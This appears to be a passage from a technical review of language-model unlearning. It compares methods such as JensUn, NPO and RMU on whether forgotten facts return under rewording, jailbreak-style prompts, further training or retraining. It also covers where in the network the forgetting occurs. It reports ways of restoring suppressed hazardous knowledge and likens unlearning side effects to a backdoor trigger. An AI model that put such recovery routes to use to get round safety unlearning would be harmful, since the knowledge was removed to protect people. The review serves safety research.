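| Model and papers | Method | Trained questions | Other questions | MMLU |
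|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, computer science | Gradient difference | 94% → 58% | 89% → 88% | 59% → 56% |
| Llama, computer science | Gradient difference | 78% → 38% | 94% → 89% | 65% → 61% |
| Llama, medicine | NPO | 72% → 27% | 56% → 15% | 65% → 47% |
| Llama, retracted papers | NPO | 76% → 2% | 85% → 44% | 65% → 56% |

The first two rows show the usual pattern, in which forgetting mostly stays with the trained questions. In the last two rows it spreads to the other questions, but Llama also loses 8 to 17 points on MMLU, so some of the apparent forgetting may be general damage. The usual pattern has exceptions, such as one OLMo run in which unlearning the second set lowered accuracy by 16 points on the first set and only 6 on the second.

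Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress answers to particular questions rather than the claims behind them. They did not test methods that locate and edit parts of the network, so the result cannot show whether SafeLLM's approach would do better.

### JensUn: training on several wordings

If forgetting stays close to the training questions, the obvious remedy is to train on more wordings. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, did this with a new loss. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer the forgotten questions with "No idea". It compares the model's probabilities $P$ with the target $Q$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

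$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

This loss has a lower bound, unlike the loss in gradient ascent. Its gradient is also small at the start of training, when the model gives the target token a low probability. If that probability is $q$, the total size of the gradient on the logits is $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$. With ordinary KL divergence, which amounts to supervised refusal training here, the size is $2(1-q)$. At $q = 0.001$, the sizes are about 0.007 and 2.0.

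The retain loss measures change from the original model, so its gradient is zero at first. Training the model strongly towards the refusal can therefore damage it before the retain loss has any effect. Singh and colleagues saw this happen with KL divergence, and the model's answers never fully recovered.

The methods were tested on 100 questions about five lesser-known historical topics, such as the Cod Wars. Training used five paraphrases of each question, and the test used 15 different ones, with and without unrelated questions and answers before them. A fact counted as forgotten only if the model failed every time.

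The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the unlearned model's ordinary answers to the original's, so 50% is ideal.

| Method | Facts still recoverable | Accuracy on retained facts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 60.1% | 50% |
| Gradient difference | 2% | 46.8% | 22% |
| NPO | 6% | 44.8% | 27% |
| SimNPO | 32% | 50.4% | 10% |
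| RMU | 12% | 59.1% | 37% |
| KL divergence | 1% | 51.3% | 36% |
| JensUn | 0% | 56.0% | 48% |

JensUn has the strongest result under rewording. Several other methods also remove nearly all the targeted content, but they damage ordinary answers much more. In their own tests, Yüce and colleagues found that models trained with JensUn gave very repetitive ordinary replies, so its advantage may depend on the model, the data or the tuning.

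JensUn did less well on RWKU, a benchmark about real famous people. Unlearning 10 people from Phi-3-Mini reduced the share of recoverable facts from 78.6% to 6.1% on ordinary questions and from 91.0% to 16.3% on fill-in-the-blank questions. With 20 people, 16.9% and 20.4% of the facts were still recoverable, respectively. The tests used single questions, not conversations, and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

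*GUARD* (2026) also reports a positive result. It unlearned facts about invented authors from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, and scored forgetting in both the reasoning and the answers. The average score was 0.77 on standard prompts and stayed at 0.68 or above under paraphrases, jailbreak-style prompts and short conversations meant to extract the facts.

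### Further training restores sentence patterns

Developers often train a released model further for their own purposes. This can bring back unlearned facts even when the new data doesn't contain them, an effect researchers call benign relearning. Results from an earlier benchmark, BLUR, suggested that the main cause was data on the same topic as the forgotten facts. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that similar sentences matter more than a shared topic. They point out that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so some models trained longer than others. With equal training, most of the effect of topic disappeared.

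The main experiment used gradient ascent, NPO and an older method called SCRUB to make Llama-2-7B-Chat forget the names of some of TOFU's invented authors. Further training on other facts about the same authors had little effect, but training on similarly worded questions about different authors often brought the forgotten names back, and restored them completely after SCRUB.

The explanation involves how unlearning affects different tokens. An answer such as "The full name of the author is ..." consists of a standard phrase, or template, followed by the name. As unlearning continued, the loss rose faster on the template than on the name. If the average loss is 8 on a template token and 2 on a name token, for example, their typical probabilities are about 0.0003 and 0.14. The model then rarely starts the sentence, but it can still finish it with the name once further training restores the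 template.

Yoon and colleagues confirmed this by supplying the template themselves, after which the model gave the forgotten name about 90% of the time. When they reworded the training questions in various ways before unlearning, both the template and the name became improbable. With enough unlearning, the model no longer gave the names, whether they supplied the template or trained it further. The varied questions also preserved more of the model's other knowledge.

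Token selection may therefore have an advantage that its developers have not tested. A method like TokenUnlearn could apply most of its unlearning to the name and leave the template unchanged. It's less clear that SafeLLM would benefit, because it seems to make most of a harmful answer unlikely. If so, further training on harmless answers with a similar structure might restore some of the harmful ones.

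Yoon and colleagues also compared unlearning with refusal training. Models trained to refuse with DPO or supervised "I don't know" answers stopped giving the names sooner, but recovered nearly all of them after a little further training. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO were more resistant to further training but still vulnerable.

JensUn does not fit this pattern neatly, since it also trains the model to give a fixed refusal. Singh and colleagues unlearned for twice as long as in their main test, then trained the models on either unrelated data or the retain set. The table shows the share of recoverable facts.

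| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated training | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL divergence | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Because the KL divergence method also trains a refusal, its result suggests that JensUn's durability comes from its loss and not just from the choice of reply or from varied questions. Unlearning for longer also mattered, since after the standard amount, training on the retain set raised JensUn's rate from 0% to 23%.

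In harder tests, Singh and colleagues also retrained JensUn's model on two of the five forgotten topics. This brought back 5% of the facts about the other three, or 15% with five times as much training. Storing the weights at lower precision recovered nothing. This is much better evidence of durable forgetting than Li and colleagues offer for SafeLLM, though it covers short historical facts, not jailbreaks for harmful instructions.

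RMU's good result may not hold for dangerous knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that Łucki and colleagues restored most of an RMU model's hazardous abilities with a very small amount of unrelated training.

### When prompts fail and retraining works

Knowledge may remain in a model even after an attempt to recover it fails. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, first released in May 2025, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) classify forgetting by whether retraining can reverse it and whether it also damages the retained abilities. They found the ideal, irreversible forgetting without such damage, very hard to achieve.

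The study mainly tested gradient ascent, NPO and training on random labels, with several retain terms, and also tried RMU and three newer methods. In the main experiments, Yi-6B unlearned research abstracts and computer code, while Qwen-2.5-7B unlearned mathematical reasoning. After one round of unlearning with the gentlest settings, gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 65.4%. With a KL retain term, accuracy fell only to 71.0%, and brief retraining then raised it to about 77%.

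Repeated rounds of unlearning sometimes made accuracy collapse on both the forget set and the retain set. In many such cases, retraining restored both. Jailbreaks, other prompts and quantisation did not restore accuracy in these collapsed models. A model that can barely answer anything is unlikely to reveal a fact because of a different prompt, so this finding doesn't show that prompts fail against a working model that forgets more selectively, which is what SafeLLM aims to produce.

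Recovery after retraining doesn't always show that the knowledge survived unlearning. In the strictest test, Xu and colleagues retrained on the forget set, so the model could have learned the material again. They also retrained on retained and unrelated data, which restored performance more slowly. Recovery from unrelated data is better evidence that the knowledge was still there, because the model can't learn it from that data.

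With stronger settings and many rounds, both kinds of accuracy stayed low even after retraining. Xu and colleagues also found one case of targeted forgetting that seemed irreversible, so lasting removal may be possible in some conditions.

Each of these tests covers a different kind of attack, and passing one is little evidence that a model would pass the others. In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) train models so that forgetting withstands small changes to the weights, but they caution that this alone does not protect against adversarial prompts or other recovery attacks.

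### Where the forgetting happens in the network

Why does forgotten knowledge come back so easily? An early answer came from Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They used DPO and gradient difference to unlearn ten well-known concepts from each of two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and OLMo-7B. They then put back parts of the original model, five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far the output returned to normal:

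$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{error after restoring the part}}{\text{error of the unlearned model}}$$

The error is the squared difference from the original model's logits. If restoring a part reduces the error from 10 to 2, the recovery score is 0.8.

Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect, with scores below 0.001 at every layer. Restoring the activation coefficients in the last two or three feed-forward layers raised the score to 0.8 or more, and also restoring the attention outputs raised it above 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that these methods change how a model retrieves knowledge rather than the knowledge in its value vectors. Lee and colleagues had found much the same when they used DPO to reduce swearing in GPT-2.

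The value-vector result is convincing, but the coefficient result is harder to interpret. The restored coefficients came from the original model, whose earlier layers had already retrieved the fact, so copying them into the last layers puts much of the original answer back just before the output. A high score shows that the fact passes through those coefficients, but not that unlearning acts mainly there.

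Later work, such as Yang and colleagues' reanalysis of DPO, suggests that the change is more distributed. But Xu and colleagues found that small changes near the output can greatly lower accuracy while leaving the model's internal representations largely intact. This finding is closer to Hong and colleagues' account. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes a proof by Mavrothalassitis and colleagues that gradient ascent fails to make networks forget when they have far more parameters than they need.

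SafeLLM differs from the methods that Hong and colleagues tested because it changes the value vectors directly. Restoring those vectors would undo its edit completely, so Hong and colleagues' main finding cannot apply to it. But other layers may still promote the same word, and later training could raise the coefficients in those layers. It would be useful to train a SafeLLM model further and check whether the edited weights had changed back or other neurons had started promoting the word.

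The closest recent method to editing an activation pathway is Yu, Duan and colleagues' *Cascade* (2026). For each candidate part of the network, it compares the average squared size of the activations on the forget set and the retain set:

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\lVert h_i \rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert h_i \rVert^2$$

Cascade selects the parts with the highest scores and trains the model to reduce the difference. It also makes the internal vectors for forgotten answers harder to tell apart and lowers the probability of those answers. Yu and colleagues report that Llama and Qwen models recover less of the forgotten material under reworded and extraction-style questions. This result supports intervening inside the network as well as on the output. But Cascade combines three changes, so its success doesn't show that suppressing the selected pathways is enough.

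### Forgotten words in harmless questions

An unlearned model can also fail when nobody is trying to recover the unlearned content. Retain-robustness is the model's ability to answer harmless questions that contain a word from the forget set. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) shows that current unlearning methods weaken this ability, and that a single such word in a question can make the model misbehave.

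The paper compares the effect to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave in a way its developer didn't intend. During unlearning, the model learns to link words in the forget set to whatever the method trains it to produce, such as scrambled internal vectors. When one of these words appears in a harmless question, it can trigger the same response. The paper proposes adding random noise while the model trains on the retain set, and reports that this improves robustness with little effect on forgetting or retained performance.

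An edit tied to single words could be particularly likely to disrupt harmless uses of those words. Suppose SafeLLM has suppressed "viruses" and a user asks how hospitals stop viruses from spreading. If the edited layer's key at that word resembles the harmful key, the layer's output changes, and attention can carry the change into the answer. The model may also need to write "viruses" in its answer, which the edit is meant to make unlikely. SafeLLM limits the total change to harmless outputs, but this gives only partial protection. DELMAN's control is probably the closest thing to a retain-robustness test of a single-word edit. In that control, linking ordinary words to a refusal badly damaged Llama-2's normal conversation.

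This problem isn't always serious with whole-answer methods. After JensUn training, only 4.2% of 4,000 answers to related harmless questions were refusals or degenerate text. A similar test for SafeLLM would compare answer quality before and after the edit on pairs of harmless questions that differ only in whether they contain a suppressed word.
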